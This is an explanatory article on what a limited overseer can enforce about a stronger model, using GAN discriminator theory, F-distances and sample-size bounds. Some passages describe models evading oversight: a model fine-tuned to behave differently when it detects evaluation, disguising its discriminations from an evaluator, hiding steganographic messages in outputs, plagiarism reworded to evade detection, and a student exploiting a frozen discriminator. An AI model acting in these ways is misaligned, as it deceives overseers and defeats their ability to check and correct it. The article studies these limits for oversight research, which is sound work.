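# What a Limited Overseer Can Guarantee About a Stronger Model

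## Overseers, discriminators and what it means to enforce a property

Oversight of an AI model means judging what the model does, during training or before release, to reward good behaviour and catch bad behaviour. The overseer may be a person, another model, or a procedure such as a set of automatic checks. Every overseer has a limited set of tests and can guarantee only what those tests can tell apart. This limit matters most when the model is more capable than the overseer, because the overseer then cannot check much of the model's work. Researchers have made the limit precise using generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 method for training image generators in which one neural network judges the output of another.

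Suppose an overseer can check whether a model's answer to an arithmetic question has the right format, such as a whole number on its own line, but not whether the answer is correct. If the model answers 418 for 17 × 24, the overseer gives it full marks, even though the right answer is 408. The overseer can't catch the error by asking again, or by asking a thousand other questions, because it checks only the format each time.

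Adding checks can rule out more wrong answers, but some may still pass. The product of 17 and 24 is 408. It must end in 8 because 7 × 4 = 28, but 418 also ends in 8. Casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by nine, rules out 418 but not 498, which has the right last digit and the right remainder. Some wrong answers will pass until the checks together distinguish 408 from every other number.

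### The claim in general terms

Some vocabulary makes the example general. A *policy* is the model under oversight, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each response for each prompt. A *test* is a function that takes a response, along with its prompt, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The format check is a test that returns only 0 or 1; a teacher's mark out of ten, divided by ten, is a test too. All the tests that an overseer is able to carry out form its *test class*, F. The *reference behaviour* is the behaviour the overseer wants, for example that of a trusted expert. A policy passes when every test in F gives it the same average score as the reference behaviour, within a small tolerance. (Where the tests are neural networks, the largest gap in average score that any of them finds is the "neural net distance".)

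If one policy has a desirable property and another lacks it, but every test in F gives both the same average score, then an overseer that judges only by those scores must reach the same verdict on both. It therefore either accepts a policy that lacks the property or rejects one that has it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a recent formal version of this argument, which groups inputs into cells whose members the evaluator cannot tell apart. A one-line proof then shows that anything the evaluator computes from what it perceives is constant on each cell.

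In this form the claim is nearly a tautology, and it does not predict that any model will misbehave. The hard questions are how much a test class leaves unconstrained when the tests are as rich as large neural networks, and whether an arrangement such as a debate between two models in front of a judge lets an overseer enforce more than it could check alone.

Mahran also concludes that a pass sets a lower bound on how finely a model can discriminate but no upper bound, because a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can answer as though it drew only the evaluator's. Using a sharper evaluator raises the lower bound, but asking harder questions does not. The theorem shows only that a suitable way of answering exists. To use it, the model would also have to know how its evaluator perceives things and be able to compute the disguise, and the theory covers neither requirement.

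An overseer can also miss a difference because it never asks the right question. The arithmetic overseer looked at every answer but saw too little of each, whereas an overseer that marks perfectly but never sets a division problem learns nothing about division. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a more difficult case, in which the policy responds to signs that it is being evaluated. Finite testing then identifies only a class of policies that look alike to the evaluator, some of which may behave quite differently elsewhere. To show that such policies exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Because the model was deliberately constructed, it shows that the problem is possible but provides little evidence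 of how common it is. Testing remains useful because it finds concrete failures and bounds behaviour on the prompts it covers.

### Enforcing a property and usually getting it

An overseer *enforces* a property when every policy that passes its tests has the property. "Every" includes policies that no training run would ever find. A single passing policy without the property, however contrived, is enough to show that the tests do not enforce it. (The reference behaviour has to pass as well. Otherwise an overseer that rejected everything would enforce any property at all.)

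"Training against these tests usually produces the property" is a different statement. It concerns the policies that a particular training method reaches from a particular starting point, and experiments can support or refute it. Suppose the format-only overseer trains a model that already knows how to multiply. The model will probably keep answering 408, and anyone who looked only at the results might credit the oversight rather than what the model knew beforehand. Conversely, tests may enforce a property even if training never finds a policy that passes them.

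A theorem that a bad policy can pass every test is not evidence that training produces bad policies, and a long run of good results does not refute the theorem. Whether the theorem or the results matter more depends on the use. Someone building an image generator can rely on methods that usually work. Someone who wants assurance about a model that may be looking for gaps in the tests has less reason to rely on them, because such a model may be looking for the very counterexamples that would otherwise seem contrived.

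In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the arithmetic case. They trained a language model with about seven billion parameters to fix bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 examples with human fixes. They rewarded one version for passing unit tests, which check that a program gives the right outputs. It learned to produce working code but rewrote programs from scratch, although its prompt included an instruction not to. Another version got its reward from a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell human fixes from the model's. This version learned to make the small, local edits typical of human programmers, but its accuracy did not improve. When the researchers multiplied the two rewards, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

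Each reward improved the properties its tests could detect. The discriminator in this experiment was fairly capable, since it started as a copy of the model it judged, with an added layer for giving a verdict. It could in principle have used correctness to tell a failed patch from a human fix, but Damani and colleagues infer that correctness was harder to learn than style. The experiment shows what training produced with these models and this much data, and a bigger discriminator might have learned to spot wrong patches. The success of the combined reward also does not show that it enforces good bug fixes in the strict sense, since a program can pass its unit tests and still be wrong on other inputs.

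### The GAN game

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the discriminator. A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives either a real sample or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two apart and improving the generator's ability to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training should end when the discriminator can no longer distinguish real samples from generated ones and outputs ½ for every sample.

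What does that ending guarantee? If a sample x has probability density p_data(x) under the real data and p_g(x) under the generator, then the best possible discriminator outputs

p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

This equals ½ everywhere exactly when the two densities are the same. So if the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance, the generator has reproduced the real distribution. In the vocabulary above, an overseer with no limits enforces equality with the reference behaviour. But the proof allows the discriminator to be any function, while an actual discriminator is a network with a fixed number of parameters, p, which measures its capacity. If that network does no better than chance, we can conclude at most that no test in its class separates the two distributions, and even that assumes training would have found such a test if one existed.

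In oversight, the generator is the policy, the real data are the reference behaviour, and the discriminator is the overseer. Some current training methods for language models use this game directly. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. The small model was the generator, and the discriminator supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored an average of 52.1 on the main test set, as graded by GPT-4o, against 51.7 for the teacher.

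Chi and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator before training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with responses that ran up to 1,300 tokens and looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A frozen discriminator amounts to a single test, while one that keeps learning can switch to any test it finds in its class. The limit on overseers already allows for this switching, since it assumes they can use every test in F.

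### How the analogy entered alignment

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano built a safety proposal on this game in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, published on Arbital, a website for explanatory essays. Hugh, a human, plays the part of the real data; Arthur, an AI system, plays the generator; and Eva, a second AI system, plays the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanatory document of a given quality, and Eva guesses whose work is whose. Arthur's only aim is to pass for Hugh. The proposal adds an aim for Hugh, who must always carry out the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, so that he demonstrates the task in a way Arthur can copy.

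The guarantee assumes that Eva can learn to distinguish success at the task from failure. Since Hugh always succeeds, Eva can tell Arthur from Hugh if Arthur fails. So if Eva cannot tell them apart, Arthur must have succeeded. This is enforcement in the strict sense. If Eva reads only the format, the argument fails because the assumption no longer holds. Christiano's argument against disaster has the same form. Hugh would almost never do anything catastrophic, so a catastrophic action by Arthur would let Eva tell them apart, provided that Eva can recognise such an action.

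Christiano also defines what this method can teach. Hugh and Arthur can both do a task, relative to Eva, if each can do it in a way that Eva cannot tell apart from the other's. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can move, but they share no way of moving. The method fails when Eva can learn to split the ways of doing a task into two sets, such that Hugh cannot learn to succeed by any way in one and Arthur cannot learn to succeed by any way in the other. An Eva that is better at telling them apart enforces more, but it also finds more such splits, which leaves fewer tasks that Arthur can learn.

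Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* illustrates both a strength and a weakness of adversarial imitation. If humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator cannot, the discriminator can detect the failure by checking the grid. But if the task is to produce photos of cat drawings, the imitator might use steganography to hide messages in its images, altering details too fine to notice. A discriminator that cannot detect the messages cannot tell the imitator from the human, though the difference may matter a great deal. The page also describes a way to avoid this problem, in which the imitator states a probability distribution over answers and is scored by the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Hidden messages then bring no advantage. But this method makes it hard to tell when the imitator is performing badly in an absolute sense, which was easy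 with the Sudoku check, and a behaviour that is easy to imitate is not guaranteed to be easy to model in this way.

The wider difficulty is called the *informed oversight* problem. Christiano had already discussed it in detail when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included it in a 2016 research agenda. That agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, asks how to train a system to act in ways that its overseer can assess accurately. Its example is a system that is supposed to write original novels but could plagiarise an existing one, rewording it enough to evade a text search. A reader comparing the two books would notice the plagiarism at once, but the overseer does not know which book to compare. The human overseer may well be more intelligent than the system, but some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect, so greater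 intelligence alone does not give an overseer the tests it needs.

Taylor and colleagues discuss having the system submit a report with its work, in this case a list of the books it drew on. They doubt that anyone can specify in advance what such a report should contain, since the system may misbehave in a way nobody anticipated. A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that the system can sometimes prove its work is good. If it submits part of a Sudoku solution, for example, it can reveal the rest. But if it submits a picture that should contain no hidden messages, no short proof can show that there are none. The system could at most prove that there is one, and it has no reason to do so. The remaining problem is how to get the arguments against a piece of work from whoever knows them.

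Taylor and colleagues distinguish their problem from *scalable oversight*, which at the time meant supervising systems when human feedback is expensive. The term now also covers methods by which a weaker overseer judges work that it could not do or fully check unaided. *Weak-to-strong supervision* trains a stronger model on labels that a weaker one produced. Those labels contain mistakes, and a student that copied every mistake would fit them perfectly, so the labels cannot enforce correct answers. The method openly relies on what training usually does, in the hope that the student will answer correctly anyway, like the model that kept writing 408 for an overseer who checked only the format.

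## How different two distributions look to a limited discriminator

The overseer's tests determine how far a policy can be from the reference behaviour and still pass. GAN theory has a way to measure this, starting from the ideal case in which the discriminator can be any function.

### What an unlimited discriminator measures

In the game that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the discriminator D earns log D(x) for a real sample x and log(1 − D(x)) for a generated one. Both scores are at best zero, and they become very negative when D is confidently wrong. The discriminator tries to make the sum of the two averages large and the generator G tries to make it small:

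min_G max_D E_data[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Here E stands for an average and z is the random noise that G turns into a sample. A discriminator that always outputs ½ scores 2 log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39, whatever the generator does. (All logarithms here are natural.)

At a point where the real density is a and the generated density is b, an output of y contributes a log y + b log(1 − y). This peaks at y = a/(a + b), the ideal output given earlier. Putting it back into the objective gives a score of

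−log 4 + 2 JS(p_data, p_g),

where JS is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Its definition uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(μ‖ν), which is the average of log(μ(x)/ν(x)) over samples x from μ. For two distributions μ and ν with the even mixture M = (μ + ν)/2,

JS(μ, ν) = ½ KL(μ‖M) + ½ KL(ν‖M).

Suppose a fair coin decides whether to draw a sample from μ or from ν. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information the sample gives about how the coin landed. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and log 2 (one bit) when they do not overlap. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that the square root of the divergence is a distance in the mathematical sense, although the divergence itself is not.

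A generator trained against an unlimited discriminator is minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the minimum, where the generated distribution exactly matches the real one, if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training can adjust the generated distribution directly. The proof doesn't cover real training, which adjusts a network's parameters instead.

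The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes no account of how far apart samples are. If every real sample is the number 0 and every generated sample is some other number θ, the divergence is log 2 whether θ is 1,000 or 0.001. The *Wasserstein distance* does register this difference. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which in this example is |θ|. It also has a description in terms of tests:

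W(μ, ν) = sup |E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]|, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. "Sup", short for supremum, means the largest of the differences, or the value they approach if there is no largest one. Moving probability over a distance r changes the average of a 1-Lipschitz function by at most r times the amount moved, which gives one half of the equivalence. The full equivalence is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

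### Distance relative to a test class

Replacing the 1-Lipschitz functions with any other test class F gives the *F-distance*:

d_F(μ, ν) = sup |E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]|, over all f in F.

This is the largest difference in average score that the tests in F can find. Two distributions are *indistinguishable to F, up to ε*, when their F-distance is at most ε. Müller (1997) named such distances *integral probability metrics* in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*. The distance depends on the choice of F. With a suitable F, it can meaningfully compare even distributions that do not overlap, as *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) points out.

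| Tests in F | Resulting F-distance |
| --- | --- |
| All functions with values from 0 to 1 | Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions | Wasserstein distance |
| All thresholds "is x at least t?" | Kolmogorov distance |
| Neural networks with p parameters | Neural net distance |
| A single format check | Difference in the share of well-formatted answers |

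Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) introduced the neural net distance in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, while asking what GAN training minimises when the discriminator is an actual network. The Wasserstein GAN, also from 2017, is named after the Wasserstein distance, but in practice it minimises a neural net distance because its discriminator is a network of limited size. The paper's framework also covers the original GAN, by applying a function φ to the discriminator's scores before averaging them. The result is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence when φ = log and every discriminator is allowed, and the plain F-distance when φ(t) = t.

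(Tests that return values from 0 to 1 can never differ by more than 1 on average, whereas a Wasserstein distance can be as large as you like. The two fit together without adjustment only on a space where no two points are more than 1 apart.)

An integral probability metric is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and assigns distance zero between any distribution and itself. It can also assign distance zero to two different distributions, so in general it is only a *pseudometric*. For example, if F contains only the format check, a policy that always answers 408 and one that always answers 418 have an F-distance of 0. It is a true metric when F separates distributions, that is, when for any two different distributions some test in F gives them different averages.

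Adding tests to F never reduces the distance, and Müller identified which additions leave it unchanged, including constants, weighted averages of existing tests, and the reversed test 1 − f for any f in F. For example, suppose an overseer can only test whether an answer has at least t words, for every t. Adding a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 with length doesn't change the distance, because the score is an average of these threshold tests. But the test "between 100 and 200 words" equals one threshold test minus another, so adding it can as much as double the distance.

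### Why samples mislead the standard measures

An overseer rarely knows the distribution of the reference behaviour, so it has to use examples instead. The *empirical distribution* of m samples gives each sample probability 1/m, and the hope is that distances between empirical distributions are close to those between the true distributions.

A distribution can be far from even a large sample drawn from it under the two standard measures, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance. Arora and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each direction. They compare it with the empirical distribution of m samples, where m may be any polynomial in d, such as d² or d¹⁰. When d is large, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, the largest possible value, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1.

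The first result holds because an unlimited discriminator can output 0 on each of the m listed points and 1 everywhere else. A fresh draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling a listed point, so this discriminator is never wrong.

The second depends on the geometry of high dimensions. Two independent draws from this Gaussian are nearly always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. When d = 1,000, the chance that they lie within 1.2 of each other is less than 1 in 30 billion. Even with a million samples, a fresh draw has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of landing within 1.2 of any of them. Turning the Gaussian into the sample therefore means moving nearly all of the probability by at least 1.2, so the Wasserstein distance exceeds 1.1. The argument holds until m is exponential in d and the samples begin to fill the space.

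The Wasserstein distance measured from samples can therefore be too large or too small. If the generator is perfect, the true distance is 0, but a sample of its output and a sample of real data are still more than 1 apart. If the generator has memorised the training examples, the measured distance is close to 0 although the true one is above 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also unreliable, even when each sample is blurred with a little random noise. Arora and colleagues show that, for small enough noise, the divergence between two samples from the same Gaussian stays within 1/m of log 2.

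These results concern the obvious estimate, which treats the samples as if they were the distribution. But for KL divergence, *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can reliably use a finite sample to tell, even approximately, which of two models has the lower divergence from the true distribution. In the paper's example, two models agree on one very common output but swap the probabilities of two extremely rare ones. The divergence between them can be arbitrarily large, even though a sample of realistic size contains neither rare output.

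### What a sample can measure

The neural net distance doesn't have this problem, and Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues gives the number of samples it needs. In the plain case, where tests return values from 0 to 1 and φ(t) = t, it is enough to have

m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

samples from each of two distributions μ and ν. Then, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), the neural net distance between the two samples is within ε of the distance between μ and ν.

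Here p is the number of parameters in the discriminator, ε is the accuracy wanted, and c is a fixed constant that does not depend on the distributions. L limits how fast the discriminator's output can change as its parameters change: moving the parameters by a distance r changes the output on any input by at most Lr. The parameters themselves must stay within a ball of radius 1. (For a general φ with values between −Δ and Δ, the bound gains a factor of Δ² and the logarithm gains a factor for how steep φ is.)

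The dimension d of the data does not appear in the formula. For a discriminator with a million parameters, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the formula gives about 1.6c billion samples. Raising L to a million less than doubles the number of samples, because it grows only with the logarithm of L. This helps because L can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of samples.

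The proof begins with a single test fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent scores strays from its true value, shows that 738 samples are enough to estimate the test's average score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, training picks the discriminator after seeing the samples. A test picked because it finds a large gap in these samples may have found a fluke. To rule that out, the estimates for all tests in F must be accurate at once.

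When the number of tests is finite, getting every estimate right takes relatively few extra samples. The chance that at least one estimate goes wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, a fact known as the *union bound*. Each individual chance shrinks exponentially as the number of samples m grows, so a million tests need only 3,501 samples for the same accuracy and confidence, less than five times as many as one test.

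A neural network with adjustable parameters stands for infinitely many tests, so the proof replaces them with a finite selection, in four steps:

1. Choose a finite *net* of parameter settings such that every possible setting lies within ε/(8L) of one in the net. The number of settings in the net is exponential in p, but its logarithm is only about p log(Lp/ε).
2. For any one discriminator in the net, the chance that its average score on the sample is off by more than ε/4 is at most 2 exp(−mε²/8). By the union bound, the chance that this happens anywhere in the net is at most that figure times the size of the net. It becomes tiny once mε² is well above p log(Lp/ε), which is where the formula for m comes from.
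3. Any other discriminator has a neighbour in the net whose output differs from its own by at most ε/8 on every input. Replacing it with the neighbour therefore costs at most ε/8 on the true distribution and ε/8 on the sample. Its total error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.
4. The same holds for the second distribution, so the difference between the two averages is off by at most ε for every discriminator. The largest difference is then off by at most ε as well.

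This argument holds however the generator was produced. Arora and colleagues use this to show that the same real samples can be reused throughout training, as long as each new version of the generator supplies fresh samples and the number of versions is at most exponential in p. So an overseer can keep one set of reference examples while the policy adapts to its verdicts, because the estimates on those examples are accurate for every test the overseer could switch to.

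Comparing sample averages is close to the best way to use the samples. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) gives lower bounds on the worst-case error of any estimator, and the error of this simple one depends on the sample size and the size of the network's weights in the same way as those bounds.

The samples still estimate only a distance relative to F. More data improve the estimate but don't change the underlying pseudometric, as *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) points out for distances based on trained classifiers. F can barely distinguish a large enough sample from the distribution it came from, so a generator could pass by reproducing a limited list of examples.

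### The trade-off between discrimination and sample size

The obvious remedy is a richer class of tests, F. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) finds that F can be very small and still guarantee that two distributions are equal when the distance between them is zero.

The condition concerns the *span* of F, the set of all finite weighted sums of tests in F plus a constant. If two distributions give every test in F the same average, they also give every function in the span the same average. So F separates all distributions if its span is *dense* in the bounded continuous functions, meaning that for any bounded continuous function and any error tolerance, some function in the span stays within that tolerance of it at every point. On a closed and bounded region, the condition is also necessary.

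Even the class of all single ReLU neurons can distinguish any two different distributions on a closed and bounded region. A ReLU neuron computes max(w·x + b, 0) for some weights w and b. Weighted sums of these neurons are neural networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function on the region. At least one neuron must therefore have a different average output under the two distributions, even if no single neuron resembles the ideal discriminator.

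A very weak overseer could therefore enforce equality with the reference behaviour if it measured a distance of exactly zero. In practice it has a tolerance ε, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

Two different distributions can look almost the same to a limited discriminator, as an example in one dimension shows. Let the set of tests F contain the ramps max(x − t, 0) for t between 0 and 1. The resulting distance, which Müller discusses, is called the *stop-loss metric* because in insurance the ramp is the part of a claim x that exceeds a threshold t. It is a true metric, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose one distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the other has density 1 + cos(20πx) on the same interval, which swings between 2 and 0 ten times. The average scores of the ramp at t differ by (1 − cos(20πt))/(20π)², which is never more than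 about 0.0005. An overseer with these tests and a tolerance of 0.001 would accept either distribution as the other. Yet the test (1 + cos(20πx))/2, which follows the waves, averages 0.75 on the wavy distribution and 0.5 on the uniform one.

The wave test is in effect a weighted sum of ramps, but the small distance does not control it because the weights are large. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a function is a weighted sum of tests in F, and the sizes of the weights add up to W, then its averages on the two distributions differ by at most W times the F-distance. The wave test needs weights that total about 1,257, so with an F-distance of 0.001, the bound allows a difference of 1.26. This is no constraint, because the test only returns values from 0 to 1 and its averages can never differ by more than 1. Finer waves need still larger weights. With 100 waves instead of ten, the difference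 is at most about 0.000005 on any ramp but still 0.25 on the matching wave test.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Zhang and colleagues compare the neural distance for single ReLU neurons with the *bounded Lipschitz distance*, whose tests are all 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most the neural distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3). To guarantee a bounded Lipschitz distance of at most 0.1, the neural distance must be about 0.01 when d = 1 but about 10⁻¹⁰ when d = 17. Images have thousands of dimensions. Because this is an upper bound, particular distributions may be much closer than it allows, but an overseer cannot rely on that to enforce closeness.

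Larger networks help even though single neurons already have a dense span. When each test has more neurons, writing the same function as a weighted sum of tests takes smaller total weights, so a given F-distance puts a tighter bound on how much the function's average can differ between the two distributions.

Zhang and colleagues bound the gap, measured in F-distance, between the trained generator and the best available one. The bound depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of F, which measures how well the best-fitting test in F can match labels assigned by coin flips. A class that can fit random labels needs more samples, because it can also find differences that exist only in the sample. For single ReLU neurons on inputs of length at most 1, about 16,000 samples bring this sampling error down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, in any number of dimensions. The bound does not depend on the size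 of the generator.

If the aim is a small bounded Lipschitz distance instead, the guaranteed error falls only as m to the power −1/(d + 3). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 8,000 times as many samples. Training on the bounded Lipschitz distance directly would do little better, with an exponent of −1/d, so the rate is slow because the distributions must be close on so many tests, not because the discriminator uses neurons.

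For tests that answer only yes or no, Aiyer and colleagues show that how well an overseer can compare two models depends on whether the *VC dimension* of F is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the tests can divide into yes and no in every possible way. If it is finite, the overseer can tell from enough samples which model is closer to the truth, to any desired precision. If it is infinite, one method picks a model at most three times as far from the truth as the better one, plus a small error, and no method can guarantee a factor below three. So with infinite VC dimension, an overseer can still roughly compare two candidates, even where it cannot measure how far either is from the reference.

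The trade-off is also milder when the overseer cares only about a chosen benchmark class of tests. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) splits a GAN's error into four parts: how well the generator can fit the data, how well the discriminators can imitate the benchmark class, and the sampling errors on the real and generated data. The benchmark class can limit the sampling error on the real data even when the discriminator class is much larger, so a bigger discriminator need not always require more real data.

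### Rare events

A fixed ε is also a poor guarantee about rare events, even when F contains exactly the right test. If the reference behaviour is catastrophic once in a million responses and the F-distance is 0.01, the policy could be catastrophic about once in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often, with every test still within tolerance.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, trace this to the use of a single number for the worst gap over all tests. They replace that number with a curve. Its value at x is the highest average score that a test in F can have under the second distribution if it averages at most x under the first. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and a system draws ten answers and returns the one that some reward function rates highest. The total variation distance between the original and new distributions can be about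 0.70, so the single-number bound allows harmful answers about 70% of the time. But the system can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the ten is harmful, which happens about 1% of the time. The curve gives this 1% bound for any reward function.

The curve requires more information than a single distance, and for some classes it brings no improvement. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that it is no better than the Wasserstein distance when F consists of all Lipschitz functions, because adding a constant to any such test gives another test in the class, so the average score carries no information. For a limited F, the curve bounds only the scores of tests in F, so, like the single distance, it does not constrain a rare failure that none of those tests detects.

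## Small samples that pass every test, and when the tests suffice

Arora and colleagues state in Corollary 3.2 that a generator that only repeats a fixed list of outputs can pass every test in F. This follows from their theorem on sample sizes if we treat the sample as a generator's output.

Let μ be the real distribution and μ̂ the empirical distribution of m stored samples from it. If m is at least the number the theorem requires, the neural net distance between μ and μ̂ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−p). If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, this means that about p/ε² stored samples can replace μ against every discriminator with p parameters.

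The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs it can produce. The support of μ̂ contains at most m outputs, while the support of μ may be infinite. The required m does not depend on μ, so more varied real data does not require a longer list.

GAN researchers already worried that a generator might memorise its training images, and they often checked by comparing generated images with the nearest images in the training set. But the corollary also covers a list of fresh samples that were not in the training set, and that check would not detect such a list.

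### A proof for finitely many tests

Suppose an overseer has a finite number N of tests, each of which scores outputs from 0 to 1. We draw m outputs from μ and store them.

1. Take any one test. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average on the list is more than ε away from its average on μ is at most 2 exp(−2mε²).
2. By the union bound, the chance that this happens for at least one of the N tests is at most 2N exp(−2mε²).
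3. This is at most δ whenever m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For a million tests, a tolerance of ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives ln(200,000,000)/0.005, or about 3,823. A list of 3,823 random outputs therefore has at least a 99% chance of matching the full distribution to within 0.05 on every one of the million tests.

To show only that such a list exists, we need a probability of success above zero, so 2,902 outputs are enough. Giving the overseer a trillion tests instead of a million raises the number of outputs needed from 3,823 to only 6,586. Tightening the tolerance to ε = 0.005 has a larger effect, raising it from 3,823 to 382,277.

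More real data would not give the overseer a better test. With a billion extra samples it could estimate each test's average on μ almost exactly, but the list's average would still be within 0.05 of that value on every test. Arora and colleagues note that their proof still works when the discriminator sees many more samples, because its capacity limits it. Extra data would let the overseer measure small gaps reliably, so it could choose a smaller ε and reject this list, but a longer list would then pass.

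A test that checks whether an output is on the list would distinguish the list from a varied μ, since it averages 1 on the list and close to 0 on μ. But F was fixed before anyone drew the list, and a million tests cannot include one for every possible list. A neural network could learn the test only if it could encode the whole list, and the corollary allows the list to have more entries than the network has parameters.

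Comparing outputs with each other would also work, because a generator with 3,823 equally likely outputs has a better than even chance of repeating one within 74 draws. The tests in F cannot detect repeats because they score one output at a time.

The theorem shows that a narrow distribution can pass, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Storing 3,823 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels takes about 47 million numbers, which a large network could hold, but training would still have to produce such a network. The result can also depend on when training stops. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, analysed a simplified GAN that adjusts the generated density directly. If training stops early, the generated distribution is close to the real one in Wasserstein distance, without the usual sharp growth in error as the dimension increases,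 but the model memorises its sample if training continues indefinitely.

### Counting a generator's distinct outputs

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether GANs of the time had such narrow outputs. Nobody can sort through hundreds of thousands of images by eye, so they used the *birthday paradox*. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays.

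If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a batch of s outputs contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The chance that no pair matches is roughly exp(−s²/(2N)), which equals ½ when N = s²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72s². So the batch size at which duplicates appear half the time gives an estimate of N. Arora and Zhang round this to s².

A GAN's output varies continuously, so exact repeats hardly ever occur, and the test looks for near-duplicates instead. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks whether any pair shows essentially the same image. For faces, the program compared pixels. For the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has 6,000 images in each of ten categories, it compared features that a separate image classifier had extracted.

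| Generator and images | Batch size at which duplicates appear at least half the time | Estimated support (s²) | With the factor 0.72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCGAN, faces | about 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 | 180,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 | 65,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 | 29,000 |
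| Stacked GAN, cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 | 7,200 |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 | 1,800 |

The face generators were trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. By this estimate, DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, could produce fewer distinct faces than its training set contained. The training images nearest to the duplicate faces looked different from them, so DCGAN had not simply copied its training set. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better than one.

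ALI, which also trains an encoder to turn images back into the generator's input, did better, but its training objective doesn't require this. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* that a generator with small support, paired with a very simple encoder, can bring that objective close to its best value.

The estimates are rough and can err in either direction. If the program misses some duplicates, the estimate is too high. If some outputs are much more common than others, it is too low. A generator that produces one particular image 10% of the time has a 61% chance of repeating it within 20 draws, however varied its other images are. Strictly, the test estimates an effective number of outputs, which is 1 divided by the chance that two random outputs match. A low figure is a sign of trouble whether the generator can produce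 only a few outputs or produces a few of them much more often than the rest.

The same three authors published a conference version, *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, in 2018. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a 2018 survey, reports that version's estimates as 640,000 and one million, while the first paper's were 160,000 and one million. The estimate grows with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch size is enough to quadruple it.

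The test did not work everywhere. For a DCGAN trained on about three million bedroom photographs, the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. The most similar clean images did not look alike. Variational autoencoders, an older type of generator that does not use a discriminator, produced faces too blurry to judge whether two were the same.

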